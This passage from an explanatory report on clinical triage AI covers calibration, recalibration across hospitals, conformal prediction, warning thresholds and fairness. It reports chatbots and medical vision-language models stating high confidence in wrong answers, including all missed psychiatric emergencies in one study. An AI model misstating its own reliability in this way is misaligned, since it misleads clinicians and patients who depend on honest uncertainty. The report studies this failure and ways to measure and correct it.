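3. It raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each result and divides by the total, so that the five probabilities add up to 1.

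Dividing the scores by *T* lowers the probability of level 3 from 0.73 to 0.57. Level 3 remains the recommendation because dividing every score by the same positive number cannot change their order. But the probability is now below the threshold, so a nurse who chose level 3 would see a warning. A software update that changed only *T* could therefore multiply the number of warnings in a department without changing any recommendations.

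Developers choose *T* by trying different values on patients with known categories and keeping the one that gives those categories the highest probability overall. In Guo and colleagues' test, this reduced the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%.

The patients used for this step must be new to the model. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments* (Lansiaux, Azzouz and colleagues, 2026) describes three triage models developed with data from 657 patients in Lille. Training accuracy reached 100%, but accuracy on the patients held back for validation was about 50%. Fitting *T* to the training patients would therefore make near-certainty look justified. The best model's reported agreement with the experts was 90%. Perfect accuracy on the 80% of patients used for training and 50% accuracy on the rest would give the same figure, so much of that agreement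 may be memorisation.

### A new hospital

Temperature scaling assumes that future patients will resemble the ones used to fit it, which may not be true at another hospital. *A clinical-deep learning model for prolonged length of stay* tested a model that predicts which patients will stay in hospital unusually long after aortic repair surgery. The calibration intercept, which is the average correction required to the model's log-odds, was almost perfect at the original hospital (0.005) but 1.633 at a second hospital. A correction of 1.633 multiplies the odds by about five, so a patient with a predicted risk of 20% would have had an actual risk of about 56%.

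The model still seemed to rank patients by risk reasonably well. Patients at the second hospital were slightly younger but stayed longer, and the researchers suggest that the hospitals differed in discharge policy, care after surgery and referrals. So a model can become miscalibrated because a hospital works differently, even if its patients are no sicker.

A change in disease prevalence has a similar effect. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) applied a model developed on a dataset in which 62.5% of patients had chronic kidney disease to one in which 23.7% did. If people with the disease look the same in both datasets, and so do people without it, the odds of disease should fall by a factor of about 5.4. A predicted 70% chance should then be about 30%, so the model should predict no disease instead. Temperature scaling cannot make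 that correction because it doesn't change which category the model rates most likely. Seven of the model's 24 inputs were also missing from routine records in the second dataset, and the researchers filled them in with typical values from the first. The study is too small and its model too weak to show how large such failures usually are, but a change in prevalence or missing inputs could occur in any hospital.

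A model that overestimates risk at a new site may have had the same fault at the original one. *A Vision Transformer for ECG-Based Detection of Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2026) used 4,092 patients from outside the original site to test a model that detects weak pumping of the heart. The model predicted an average risk of 28.4%, but only 8.72% of the patients had the condition. The researchers traced this to training, in which they had deliberately over-represented patients with the condition. They corrected it with Platt scaling, which multiplies the model's raw score by one number and adds another. They fitted both numbers at the original site, and the average prediction at the new site fell to 8.6%. The correction probably would not have worked so well if differences in the new patients had caused the overestimate.

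That team adjusted its decision cut-off to match the recalibrated scores, so the model flagged the same patients as before. If a hospital recalibrated its model but kept the warning threshold at 70%, it would show the warning for different patients.

A model can also stay well calibrated when it is used in a new place. *Development and external validation of a novel prediction model* tested a tool for identifying severely injured patients on data from 29,737 people in the Utrecht region of the Netherlands and found almost no overall bias. A hospital has to measure whether its own model is still calibrated, and many cannot look up the answer. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, a systematic review, found that only a third of the models in use had been checked for calibration.

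### Averages that hide errors

A model's scores can be calibrated across all patients but not within each age group. Suppose 1,000 patients each have a score of 0.70, and the AI is right for 700 of them. It is right for 592 of the 800 patients under 65 (74%), but for only 108 of the 200 older patients (54%). None of the 1,000 patients would trigger the warning, although the AI gave the wrong level to nearly half of the older ones.

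The groups can also be the categories the model predicts. *Enhancing decision-making in glioblastoma surgery through an explainable human-AI collaboration* describes a model that predicts how much of a brain tumour surgeons can remove. On 174 patients from other hospitals, its probabilities were too high for complete removal and too low for the two categories of partial removal. Raising the temperature would lower the model's confidence in every prediction, including predictions of partial removal, for which its probabilities were already too low.

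Sometimes a model is poorly calibrated in only one part of the scale. A model for predicting stroke after surgery was well calibrated overall at two further hospitals with more than 86,000 patients in total, but *Risk factor analysis and creation of an externally-validated prediction model* reports that it overestimated the risk for patients with the highest predictions. The scores around 70% matter most for the warning, and good overall calibration is only weak evidence that those scores are accurate.

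Local recalibration brings predictions closer to actual rates on average, but small groups remain hard to check. *Paediatric Index of Mortality 3 in Sweden* found about two-thirds as many deaths among children in intensive care as a standard risk score predicted. After recalibration, the ratio of actual to predicted deaths in a separate set of patients was 0.97 in paediatric units and 0.86 in other intensive care units. The plausible range for the second ratio was 0.52 to 1.32, which is too wide to tell whether those units need their own correction.

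The most urgent triage level, level 1, has the same problem in an extreme form. Only four of the 657 patients in Lansiaux and colleagues' data were at this level, and only one of them was in the validation set. Measured accuracy for a single patient can only be 0% or 100%. A hospital would need roughly 320 level 1 recommendations with similar confidence scores to estimate an accuracy of about 70% to within five percentage points. If level 1 were as rare as in Lille, collecting them would take more than 50,000 triaged patients, even if every level 1 recommendation had a score in the right range. A large error in confidence at this level would also barely change the overall ECE. If level 1 made up 0.6% of recommendations and their confidence was 50 points too high, they would add at most 0.3 points to the ECE.

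### Who decides what is right

Every calibration measure needs a correct answer for each patient, and in triage the correct answer is often a matter of opinion. In Lille, three senior emergency physicians independently reviewed each of 657 cases and initially disagreed on 155 (23.6%). They settled these by discussion and majority vote. A patient who split the experts two to one is then recorded as, say, level 3, with no sign of the disagreement, and the AI's answer is marked right or wrong against that level. If the AI's confidence for such a patient is 0.67, that score may reflect the experts' doubt very well, but a nurse who re-checked the patient might find nothing that resolved it.

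Using three experts per patient is expensive, so many datasets use the level that the triage nurse chose at the time. *From Promising Capability to Pervasive Bias* (2025) describes those levels in MIMIC, a large American database of hospital records, as prone to mistakes, and treats a Korean dataset whose levels experts set afterwards as more reliable. *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage* (2026) judged its models by how often they agreed with nurses. The triage model *CRS-Triage* (2026) achieved an excellent ECE of 0.021 on MIMIC's emergency records, but this probably means that its confidence matched how often it reproduced the nurse's level.

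If developers calibrate a model to nurses' choices, a score of 0.62 for level 3 is a forecast that a nurse has a 62% chance of choosing level 3. When she does choose it, the forecast is correct, but the software still warns her because the model gave that choice only a 62% chance. The score no longer estimates the chance that her level is wrong, though it may still have some value, since patients on whom nurses disagree are probably harder to assess.

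A patient's later outcome cannot establish whether the triage level was correct. *Transparent comparisons of Emergency-Department prioritization policies* points out that some hospitals judge triage by admission to intensive care and others by expert consensus. A model could be well calibrated to one standard and badly to the other. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) gives the example of a patient with stroke-like symptoms who is given an urgent level, but doctors later rule out a stroke and send the patient home. An outcome-based label would count the nurse's decision as a mistake, even though it was correct given what she knew.

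### Calibration when the clinician agrees

A model could pass every test above and still have the wrong score for the cases in which the warning appears. In the earlier example of a nurse who judges independently, the AI's score of 60% is perfectly calibrated over all patients, but the AI is right for 93% of patients when the nurse agrees with it and 33% when the nurse disagrees. The 60% is an average across both groups, so it is too low for the first and too high for the second.

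The gap depends on how the nurse's choices relate to the AI's. The table shows how high the AI's score must be for a level they both choose to have a 70% chance of being right. It uses the same invented nurses as before and assumes that their habits do not change with the AI's score.

| Nurse | AI score needed |
|---|---|
| Judges independently | 20% |
| Judges for herself, but the same patients mislead her and the AI | 47% |
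| Copies the AI for 80% of patients | 67% |
| Always copies the AI | 70% |

A threshold of 70% therefore means what it appears to mean only if the nurse adds no judgment of her own. When a nurse uses her own judgment and chooses the same level as the AI, the displayed score understates how reliable that level is.

*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) studies a closely related problem for yes-or-no decisions. It shows that a rational person can make the best use of an AI's confidence if that confidence rises and falls with her own, a property called human-alignment. One way to guarantee this is to calibrate the AI separately within groups of cases about which the person is equally confident. The paper's analysis uses the clinician's confidence, while the warning uses the category she chose, but both need a score that remains accurate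 once her opinion is known.

Some experimental evidence supports aligning an AI's confidence with its user's. In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025), 703 people played an online card game with an AI's help. They made better decisions when the AI's confidence was more closely aligned with their own, and recalibrating it to their confidence improved both alignment and decisions. A card game has known odds and no patients waiting, so the size of the benefit may not carry over to a hospital. The method also requires clinicians to record an opinion before they see the AI's, a step many systems don't include.

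### When a language model states its confidence

General-purpose chatbots often give no usable probability for a category, but users can ask them how sure they are. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) did this with 112 invented psychiatric cases. Each chatbot read a message from a patient or relative, chose one of four levels of urgency and rated its confidence as low, medium, high or unknown.

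Of the 1,665 confidence ratings available, 95.6% were "high". Overall accuracy was about 53%, so even if every correct answer had been rated "high", at most 56% of the answers with that rating would have been correct. The chatbots rated 23 of 415 emergencies as less urgent than they were, and their confidence was "high" in all 23.

If software had treated "high" confidence as above 70%, the warning could have appeared in fewer than one case in 20, and in none of the missed emergencies. Checking whether the chatbots gave the same answer each time would have worked little better. When the researchers sent the same messages twice more, the answers were nearly identical, though the settings limited randomness.

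Some of the apparent errors reflect the difficulty of the task. Fifty clinicians rated the same cases, and pairs of them chose the same level only 63% of the time. Nearly all the chatbots' mistakes (97%) were also on the cautious side. But the confidence ratings were still not useful, since a useful rating would have been lower for the cases on which the clinicians disagreed.

Models can learn to do better. Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026), in *Just how sure are you?*, retrained two small models that answer multiple-choice questions about medical images and give their confidence on a ten-point scale. Before training, one of them, Qwen2-VL, had an average confidence of 98% when it was right and 95% when it was wrong on the easiest set of questions. The models also produced fluent descriptions of findings when the researchers replaced the scan with a black rectangle. The training method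 uses that weakness:

1. The researchers prepare four versions of each question, with the real image or a black one, and with the original answer options or altered ones.
2. The model answers each version ten times, and the share of right answers becomes the target for its confidence.
3. Training moves the stated confidence towards that target. If accuracy falls when the image disappears, confidence has to fall by the same amount.
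4. Two further penalties discourage extreme confidence without good evidence and keep the model's answers close to those it gave before.

Average ECE across three sets of questions fell from 0.416 to 0.155 for MedGemma, the other model, and from 0.558 to 0.169 for Qwen2-VL. The averages conceal important differences, as MedGemma's results show:

| Question set | Accuracy before training | ECE, before and after | AUROC, before and after |
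|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA (easiest) | 70.5% | 0.146, 0.184 | 0.628, 0.926 |
| PMC-VQA | 45.5% | 0.445, 0.097 | 0.533, 0.640 |
| MedXpertQA (hardest) | 23.8% | 0.656, 0.184 | 0.486, 0.514 |

After training, the model's calibration on the easiest questions was slightly worse, but its discrimination was excellent. It answered 80.5% of these questions correctly, but its confidence averaged only 72% for right answers and 32% for wrong ones, so it had become underconfident. A warning triggered below 70% confidence would catch most of its errors but also flag many right answers, so a lower cut-off would suit this model better.

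On the hardest questions, expected calibration error (ECE) fell sharply, but discrimination stayed at chance. The model had become less confident overall but no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Warnings would appear on both, so the nurse would learn only that the questions were hard. Senoglu and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their models were small, and free-text answers would be harder to calibrate than multiple choice.

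Calibration can also vary with the model and the wording of the prompt. In Prat and colleagues' bladder study, the most detailed of three prompts produced the best-calibrated answers, but ECE still ranged from 0.053 for GPT-5-Mini to 0.194 for GPT-5.2, a newer and larger model. The images came from only 23 patients, so the exact figures are uncertain. Even so, a hospital that changed its prompt or upgraded its model would have to assume that a confidence of 70% no longer meant the same thing.

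### Prediction sets

An alternative to a single recommendation with a score is a prediction set, a short list of categories that is likely to contain the right one. The usual method is conformal prediction, which *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) examines together with temperature scaling. In its simplest form, a hospital that wants the list to contain the right level for at least 90% of patients proceeds as follows:

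1. It takes 999 past patients whose correct level it knows and who played no part in training.
2. For each one, it subtracts the probability that the model gave to the correct level from 1. A large result means that the model was badly surprised.
3. It sorts the results from smallest to largest and takes the 900th. Suppose this is 0.85.
4. For each new patient, it lists every level with a probability of at least 1 − 0.85 = 0.15.

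For the man with the aching jaw, the model gave level 3 a probability of 0.62, level 2 a probability of 0.24, and each of the other three levels 0.10 or less. His list would be levels 2 and 3. The list is more useful to the nurse than "AI confidence: 62%" because she can see from it which mistake to look for. She can consider what would make him a level 2, and then ask about his jaw or about exertion. A warning could appear whenever the level she chose matched the AI's first choice but the list also included another level.

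The 90% guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, but the lists become longer. The guarantee requires new patients to resemble the 999, so a move to another hospital can break it, just as it breaks temperature scaling. The "right level" is the one in the reference labels, which include any mistakes the nurses or experts made.

The 90% guarantee also applies to patients as a whole, not to this particular man's list. The lists could meet it and still fail much more often for older patients than for younger ones. If 0.6% of patients are level 1, the lists could omit that level for all of them and overall coverage would fall by only 0.6 percentage points.

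A hospital can prevent this by setting a separate cut-off for each level, but 90% coverage requires at least nine past cases per level. With only four cases at level 1, as in Lille, there is no valid cut-off, and the only way to guarantee 90% coverage for that level is to include it on every patient's list.

The guarantee also does not apply to the patients on whom the nurse and the AI agree. To promise 90% coverage for them, the hospital would have to calculate the cut-off from past cases in which a nurse and the AI chose the same level, and recalculate it if nurses began to copy the AI more often.

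## Choosing the threshold

A low-confidence agreement warning is worth showing when the mistakes it is likely to help clinicians correct outweigh the right answers it is likely to make them change to wrong ones and the time it takes. The threshold should be set where the benefit equals the harm and lost time. That point depends on the consequences of mistakes and on how clinicians respond to the warning, so a 70% threshold could suit one department and do harm in another.

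### The break-even point

Suppose a nurse and an AI model have chosen the same triage level. Whether the software should warn her depends on six quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the shared level is right.
- *g* is the added chance, if the level is wrong, that the warning leads her to correct it.
- *h* is the chance, if the level is right, that the warning leads her to change it to a wrong one. (The rule used the same letter for the clinician's category, which plays no part here.)
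- *L* is the harm that correcting a wrong level prevents.
- *M* is the harm that spoiling a right level causes.
- *k* is the cost of the interruption, which every warning incurs.

The shared level is wrong with a probability of 1 − *p*, so the expected benefit of the warning is (1 − *p*) × *gL*. The expected cost is *p* × *hM*, plus *k*. The break-even point follows in three steps:

1. The warning is worthwhile if (1 − *p*) × *gL* > *p* × *hM* + *k*.
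2. Collecting the terms that contain *p* gives *gL* − *k* > *p* × (*gL* + *hM*).
3. Dividing both sides by *gL* + *hM* gives the rule: warn if *p* < (*gL* − *k*) / (*gL* + *hM*).

In an invented example, a wrong level costs 100 points of harm, whether the nurse failed to correct it or the warning caused it, and an interruption costs 3. The warning leads her to correct 20% of wrong levels and to spoil 5% of right ones. The break-even point is then (20 − 3) / (20 + 5) = 0.68, close to the proposed 70%. Small changes to the inputs move it a long way:

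| Change to the example | Break-even point |
|---|---|
| None | 0.68 |
| Correcting a wrong level prevents 300 points of harm | 0.88 |
| The warning corrects only 5% of wrong levels | 0.20 |
| An interruption costs 10 points | 0.40 |
| The warning never spoils a right level | 0.85 |
| A second look always finds the right level | 0.97 |

At a break-even point of 0.20, the software should warn only if a shared level is less than 20% likely to be right. That would hardly ever happen, so the hospital would do better without the warning. But if a second look always led to the right level, the software should interrupt the nurse for nearly every patient.

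### How clinicians respond

Three of the five changes in the table affect only what the nurse does after the warning, not the AI or the stakes. A hospital therefore cannot set the threshold from the model's accuracy alone. It also needs *g* and *h*, which nobody seems to have measured for this warning.

The dermatology study by Wies and colleagues involved no warning, but it gives a rough idea of how often physicians might correct or introduce errors after one. When the AI agreed with them, physicians corrected 13% of their wrong diagnoses and changed 7% of their right ones to wrong ones. If a warning produced the same rates, the break-even point would be about 0.50 with the other values from the example, and only 0.65 if interruptions did no harm.

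The threshold also affects *g*, because clinicians who see more warnings tend to pay less attention to each. Suppose that correcting a wrong level prevents 300 points of harm and that *g* is 0.20 when the threshold is 0.68. The break-even threshold is then 0.88. If raising the threshold to 0.88 adds enough warnings to reduce *g* to 0.10, the break-even threshold drops to 0.77. Assuming that *g* falls steadily as the threshold rises from 0.68 to 0.88, the threshold in use equals the break-even threshold at about 0.82. The best threshold is below that, because each extra warning also reduces the attention clinicians pay to all the others.

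When even experts disagree about a patient, a second look may not resolve the case. If low scores often come from such patients, *g* could be smallest where *p* is lowest, and using a single value of *g* would make the warning look more useful than it is.

The break-even point applies to *p*, which is higher than the displayed confidence if the nurse judges for herself. If the break-even point is 0.68 and the displayed confidence is 60%, the software should warn the nurse from the earlier example who copies the AI for 80% of patients, but not the nurse who judges independently.

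### Different mistakes, different cut-offs

Under-triage means giving a patient a level that is not urgent enough, which can leave someone with a heart attack in the waiting room. Over-triage means giving a level that is too urgent, which takes a bed or a doctor's time from someone who needs it more. If we count under-triage as 300 points of harm and over-triage as 100 (an invented ratio), the break-even point depends on the level that the nurse and the AI both chose.

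At the ends of the scale, a mistake can go in only one direction:

| Shared level | If the level is wrong | If the warning spoils a right level | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most urgent) | Over-triage, 100 points | Under-triage, 300 points | 0.49 |
| 5 (least urgent) | Under-triage, 300 points | Over-triage, 100 points | 0.88 |

The hospital should be much more willing to make a nurse doubt a level 5 rating than a level 1 rating. With a single threshold of 70%, the system would warn too often about the most urgent patients and too rarely about the least urgent.

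For the levels in between, the model's other probabilities indicate which mistake is more likely. The man with the aching jaw had a probability of 0.62 for level 3, 0.25 for the two more urgent levels together and 0.13 for the two less urgent ones. If level 3 was wrong, under-triage was about twice as likely as over-triage, and correcting the mistake would prevent about 232 points of harm on average. Assuming that a needless change would move him to a more urgent level, his break-even point is about 0.84. Another patient with the same balance of risks and a *p* of 0.75 would get a warning under that cut-off but not under the general one of 0.68.

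The threshold depends heavily on the three-to-one ratio, and a hospital would have to choose its own. The ratio would also change with the queue, because over-triage does more harm when beds are scarce. Setting separate cut-offs also requires enough past patients at each level to estimate *p*, and level 1 patients may be too rare for that.

### Eight hundred shared decisions

This invented example shows how a threshold affects a department's workload. Nurses and the AI choose the same level for 800 of 1,000 patients, and the scores are calibrated for shared decisions, so the confidence equals *p*.

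| Confidence band (centre) | Shared decisions | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 40 | 18 |
| 0.65 | 80 | 28 |
| 0.75 | 160 | 40 |
| 0.85 | 240 | 36 |
| 0.95 | 280 | 14 |
| Total | 800 | 136 |

The next table compares three thresholds, using the starting values for how nurses respond (they correct 20% of wrong levels and change 5% of right ones to wrong ones). The last two columns show the net benefit in points, after subtracting points for the interruptions.

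| Threshold | Warnings | Wrong levels flagged | Corrected | Right levels spoiled | Net benefit, *L* = 100 | Net benefit, *L* = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 40 | 18 (13%) | 3.6 | 1.1 | 130 | 850 |
| 0.70 | 120 | 46 (34%) | 9.2 | 3.7 | 190 | 2,030 |
| 0.80 | 280 | 86 (63%) | 17.2 | 9.7 | −90 | 3,350 |

Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 flags nearly twice as many mistakes. But nurses also change some correct levels to wrong ones, so only two more patients end up at the right level, with 160 more interruptions. With equal stakes, that gain is too small to justify the interruptions. If correcting a wrong level prevents 300 points of harm, 0.80 is the best of the three thresholds.

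A threshold of 0.70 flags 34% of the 136 mistakes, but nurses correct only about nine, or 7% of the total. A supplier could truthfully advertise the 34% figure. If nurses corrected 5% of the wrong levels they were warned about, all three thresholds would do net harm when the stakes are equal, and the highest threshold would do the most.

### Accuracy against coverage

Developers rarely publish this kind of calculation. They more often compare accuracy with coverage, the share of cases that go through without review. In the example above, a threshold of 0.70 gives 85% coverage, and 87% of the decisions that go through are right. At 0.80, coverage falls to 65% and accuracy rises to 90%. Neither figure measures how many reviews are worth doing to prevent one mistake.

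In *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives*, Ali, Li and colleagues (2026) set a confidence threshold for a model that sorts orthopaedic notes in English, Hindi and Punjabi into six categories, such as spinal and hip problems. They tested thresholds from 0.50 to 0.75, in steps of 0.05, on a set of notes reserved for tuning. They chose 0.60 as the best balance between accuracy and the number of notes sent for review, and fixed it before the final test.

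Their system does not rely on confidence alone. It accepts a category only if the note passes three checks:

1. The model's confidence is at least 0.60.
2. The note contains symptoms that support the category, according to a list that physicians reviewed.
3. The text shows no sign of language trouble, such as an unexpected mixture of scripts.

On 5,000 notes, the full system accepted 72.3% and was correct on 84.4% of those. A confidence-based policy accepted slightly more (75.0%) but was correct on only 80.2%. Ali and colleagues set up each policy separately, so the comparison cannot isolate what each check contributes. The evidence check is still attractive for a warning because a nurse who reads that nothing in the record supports level 3 knows where to start checking. If she reads only "AI confidence: 62%", she has to guess what is wrong.

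Of the roughly 1,385 notes that the system held back, about 861 had a wrong category, so a reviewer would find a mistake in 62% of them, compared with 38% at the 0.70 threshold in the 800-decision example. However, the model was right about only 71.5% of these 5,000 notes before any checks, compared with 87.9% in the full test. A random sample that large would not differ by 16 points by chance. If 87.9% is closer to the true accuracy, 5,000 notes would contain about 605 mistakes, and at most 44% of the notes held back could be wrong.

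Other developers give less justification for their cut-offs. *CLIN-LLM*, a system that suggests diagnoses from patients' symptoms and vital signs, set its uncertainty cut-off on validation data and sent about 18% of test cases to an expert. *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm*, a study of software that looks for bleeding in the brain on CT scans, argues for a cut-off of 60%. At that cut-off, AUROC rose from 0.797 to 0.865 and the number of missed haemorrhages fell by three, to 16, but radiologists would have had to review 73 more scans.

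About 24 extra reviews for each haemorrhage found seems worthwhile, given the harm a missed one can do. But the comparison was between a 60% cut-off and no cut-off, so it supports having one but doesn't show whether 50% or 70% would have been better.

### Hiding low scores

Some products show clinicians only results that meet a certainty threshold. Siemens Healthineers' AI-Rad Companion Chest X-ray scores each of five findings from 1 to 10 for certainty that it is present, and displays only scores of 6 or more. Morton (2023) reports this cut-off in *AI proves useful for confirming negative findings on chest x-rays* but does not explain it.

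This is nearly the reverse of a low-confidence warning. A radiologist who sees no mark for a lung lesion cannot tell whether the software scored it 1 or 5. The researchers in the study Morton describes suggested that radiologists could use the software to reassure themselves when they had found nothing. But the software missed 17% of lung lesions and 46% of cases of atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. If the radiologist also missed one of these, the blank display would be false reassurance, and a score of 5 would be a useful clue that the product does not show.

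*The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan* examined the scores below the cut-off for 82 patients whose strokes the software had missed on CT. The median score was 0.18, and about a quarter of the missed cases had intermediate scores. The study interprets the low scores as a sign that the software was uncertain. If a score is the probability of a stroke, though, 0.18 means 82% confidence that there was none. With a warning threshold of 70% confidence, most of the missed strokes would then have produced no warning.

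### Is there a reason for 70%?

Published reasons for choosing 70% in particular seem scarce. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Distance-Based Ensemble Framework with SHAP Analysis* gives one for its diabetes prediction model. It uses an analysis of calibration in validation data to divide predictions into three bands. Scores above 0.9 need no added review, those above 0.7 and up to 0.9 could benefit from some basic checking, and those of 0.7 or less call for further examination, more tests or a specialist.

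Whether 70% is too low to act on depends on the consequences of a mistake and the burden of the extra examination, so good calibration can't establish it. The figure also doesn't transfer easily from diabetes to triage. With two possible answers, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 50%, so 70% is fairly near the bottom of the range, whereas with five triage levels the minimum is 20%.

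A hospital can also use the break-even formula in reverse, to find what it would have to assume for a 70% threshold to be right. With equal stakes and the other starting values, the warning would have to lead clinicians to correct about 22% of the wrong levels it flagged. If correcting a wrong level prevented 300 points of harm, 7% would be enough. Both figures refer to *p*, not to the displayed confidence.

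A round number may still be a reasonable place to start a trial. In the 800-decision example, any threshold between 0.60 and 0.70 that included some of the 0.65 band would have been worthwhile. The difference between 130 and 190 points is small compared with the uncertainty about how nurses respond. After starting at 70%, the hospital would need a reason to keep that threshold.

### Repeated runs as a measure of confidence

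A better confidence measure can improve both accuracy and coverage. In *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026) compared several measures for an AI agent, a language model that works through a whole consultation by itself. The agent questions a simulated version of a real patient, requests examination findings and test results from that patient's record, and gives a diagnosis. The main test used 551 hospital cases and seven possible conditions, including appendicitis and pneumonia.

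The researchers ran each case through the diagnostic model five times and used a separate language model to measure how similar the five diagnoses were in meaning, which they called consistency. They also calculated the diagnostic model's internal probability, an average of the probabilities it assigned to each piece of text in its diagnosis. Consistency separated right diagnoses from wrong ones better than internal probability did, with an AUROC of 0.860 compared with 0.747.

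| Cases that the agent handles alone | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 90.6% |
| Internal probability of at least 0.98 | 22.5% | 97.6% |
| Consistency of at least 0.90 | 49.4% | 98.9% |

With the consistency cut-off, the agent would handle 272 cases alone and get three wrong. Zhang and colleagues compared the cut-offs on the same 551 cases, so this result may look slightly better than it should. Three mistakes are also too few to estimate the error rate precisely, and it could plausibly be as high as 3%.

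Clinicians would review the other 279 cases, which contained 49 of the 52 mistakes, but the agent's diagnosis was already right in 230 of them (82%). That may be acceptable for a full review, in which a clinician works out the diagnosis afresh. Whether it is acceptable for a soft prompt depends on the values assumed. At the starting values, a warning is worthwhile only when *p* is below 0.68, so prompting a clinician about all 279 cases would do more harm than good. Setting *L* to 300 points raises the break-even point to 0.88, which would justify the prompts. These percentages describe the agent alone, and a clinician's independent agreement would raise *p*.

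In a further test, the researchers withheld the medical history from the simulated patient. The agent's accuracy fell to 70.2%, and its consistency also fell sharply. Internal probability changed much less, and for pneumonia it rose as accuracy dropped. This is good evidence against trusting internal probability when information is missing.

The test may overstate how well consistency would work when a patient's history is missing. The simulated patient had to invent the missing history and could invent a different one on each run. In an emergency department, all five runs would lack the same fact, so they could agree on the same wrong diagnosis. The team found repeated mistakes like this on another set of cases, where the agent kept choosing a familiar diagnosis and overlooking the detail that ruled it out. A few apparent mistakes were errors in the answer key. One patient had epiploic appendagitis,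 an inflammation of fatty tissue on the bowel, but the hospital's coding system had no code for that condition, so the record listed diverticulitis.

The 0.90 cut-off is specific to this set-up. With three runs per case, the same cut-off let through seven mistakes, and with ten runs it let through one. At a cut-off of 0.85, changing the model that compared the diagnoses raised coverage from 62.6% to 73.9% without making the accepted diagnoses more accurate. On 990 harder cases from published reports, with a different language model as the agent, the highest accuracy at any cut-off was 89.9%, with 32.0% coverage. Five runs also need about five times as much computing as one, which a hospital would have to pay for at every visit.

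Developers can also set a tolerable error rate and have the model decline to answer when it cannot meet that rate. *I don't know* (Abdulai, Storm and Ehrlich, 2025) applied conformal prediction to 560,486 adult emergency visits to predict where patients would go after triage. With this method, the developer chooses a coverage level, such as 90% coverage of the right answer, instead of a confidence threshold. Someone still has to decide whether one failure in ten is tolerable, which means weighing the same harms as before.

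### One cut-off, unequal warnings

A threshold that is the same for everyone can still produce more warnings for some groups of patients than for others. Suppose the 800 shared decisions divide equally between two groups, and that each group has the same pattern of right and wrong levels, with 68 mistakes among 400 decisions. The only difference is that the AI's scores may be wrong for one of them. With a threshold of 0.70, the results would be:

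| AI's scores for the group | Warnings per 400 decisions | Mistakes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 60 | 23 of 68 (34%) |
| 10 points too low | 140 | 43 of 68 (63%) |
| 10 points too high, up to a maximum of 100% | 20 | 9 of 68 (13%) |

If the confidence scores are too low, nurses interrupt their work more than twice as often for that group, even though the nurses and the AI are equally accurate for it. When the stakes are equal, the 80 additional warnings do slightly more harm than good. If the scores are too high, most mistakes about the group are not re-checked.

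Models tend to be less certain about groups that are scarce in their training data. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) examined the consequences under UK law, using lending and predictions of reoffending as examples. They compared withholding uncertain predictions, so that a person decides unaided, with showing them flagged as uncertain. They prefer flags because withholding disproportionately sends some groups into a separate process that may be slower and less consistent, and it discards predictions that could still be informative.

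Sargeant and colleagues worry most that a flag may lead a decision-maker to overrule an uncertain prediction that favours the person being assessed. The flag is meant to prompt careful thought, but it may give a biased lender or judge an excuse. They cite evidence that most human overrides of algorithms are no better than random or favour people who already have an advantage. The equivalent in triage would be a nurse who agreed with the AI that a patient was urgent, then saw the warning and moved the patient to a less urgent level. If warnings appeared more often for one ethnic group, that group would be more exposed to such changes.

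The comparison with lending has limits. A loan applicant gains nothing from a lender's doubts about a favourable prediction, but a patient may benefit if a nurse comes back after a warning to ask another question. More frequent warnings for a group are therefore not a disadvantage in themselves, and could be what the group needs if the AI makes more mistakes about its members.

The orthopaedic system seems to be an example. It held back 30% of Punjabi notes and 25% of English ones, but its model was also less accurate on the Punjabi notes (69.5% against 73.2%). Among the notes it accepted, the accuracy gap narrowed from 3.7 to 2.2 percentage points. Patients with Punjabi notes would wait for a review more often but face fewer unreviewed mistakes. Zhang and colleagues also found that their agent was less accurate for older patients. They could not tell whether the cause was harder cases, poorer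 records or bias in the model, and called for a dedicated audit.

*Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* offers some reassurance about withholding predictions. In its simulation, which used records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center and a large emergency dataset, software withheld predictions it judged unreliable. Where the model was better than the clinicians, the two together did better than the clinicians alone, and results did not become less fair across groups. But the simulation relied on assumptions about how often clinicians would accept a prediction, and any bias in how real clinicians respond to a flag or a missing prediction would change the results.

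Under the UK's Equality Act, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. A hospital that used one threshold for everyone might have to explain why it had not chosen a less discriminatory alternative. Sargeant and colleagues list recalibration and separate thresholds for each group as alternatives, though an earlier version of their paper warned that treating groups differently by design may be direct discrimination. Where the scores are wrong, recalibration is the safer choice because it can remove the cause of the unequal warnings while keeping one threshold for everyone. Public bodies must also look into such effects before they deploy a system, so an NHS hospital would need to ask the supplier for calibration results by patient group before buying one.

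## Soft prompts, hard stops and withheld recommendations

After a hospital decides which shared triage levels deserve a second look, it has to decide how strongly the software should encourage one. The proposed warning is a soft prompt, which is fairly mild. Milder designs only display a confidence score and rely on the nurse to notice it. The most restrictive design hides the AI's recommendation, so the nurse has to decide without it.

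| Design | What the nurse must do | Time it takes | How she can get past it without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed score | Nothing | A glance | Skip the number |
| Coloured flag | Nothing | A glance | Stop noticing the colour |
| Dismissible message (soft prompt) | Close it or carry on | A few seconds | Click it away unread |
| Required reason (hard stop) | Pick or type a reason before confirming | Up to a minute | Pick the first reason on the list |
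| Delayed recommendation | Wait before seeing the AI's level | The length of the delay | Do something else, then copy the level |
| Withheld recommendation | Choose a level alone | As long as an unaided decision | Pick the most common level |

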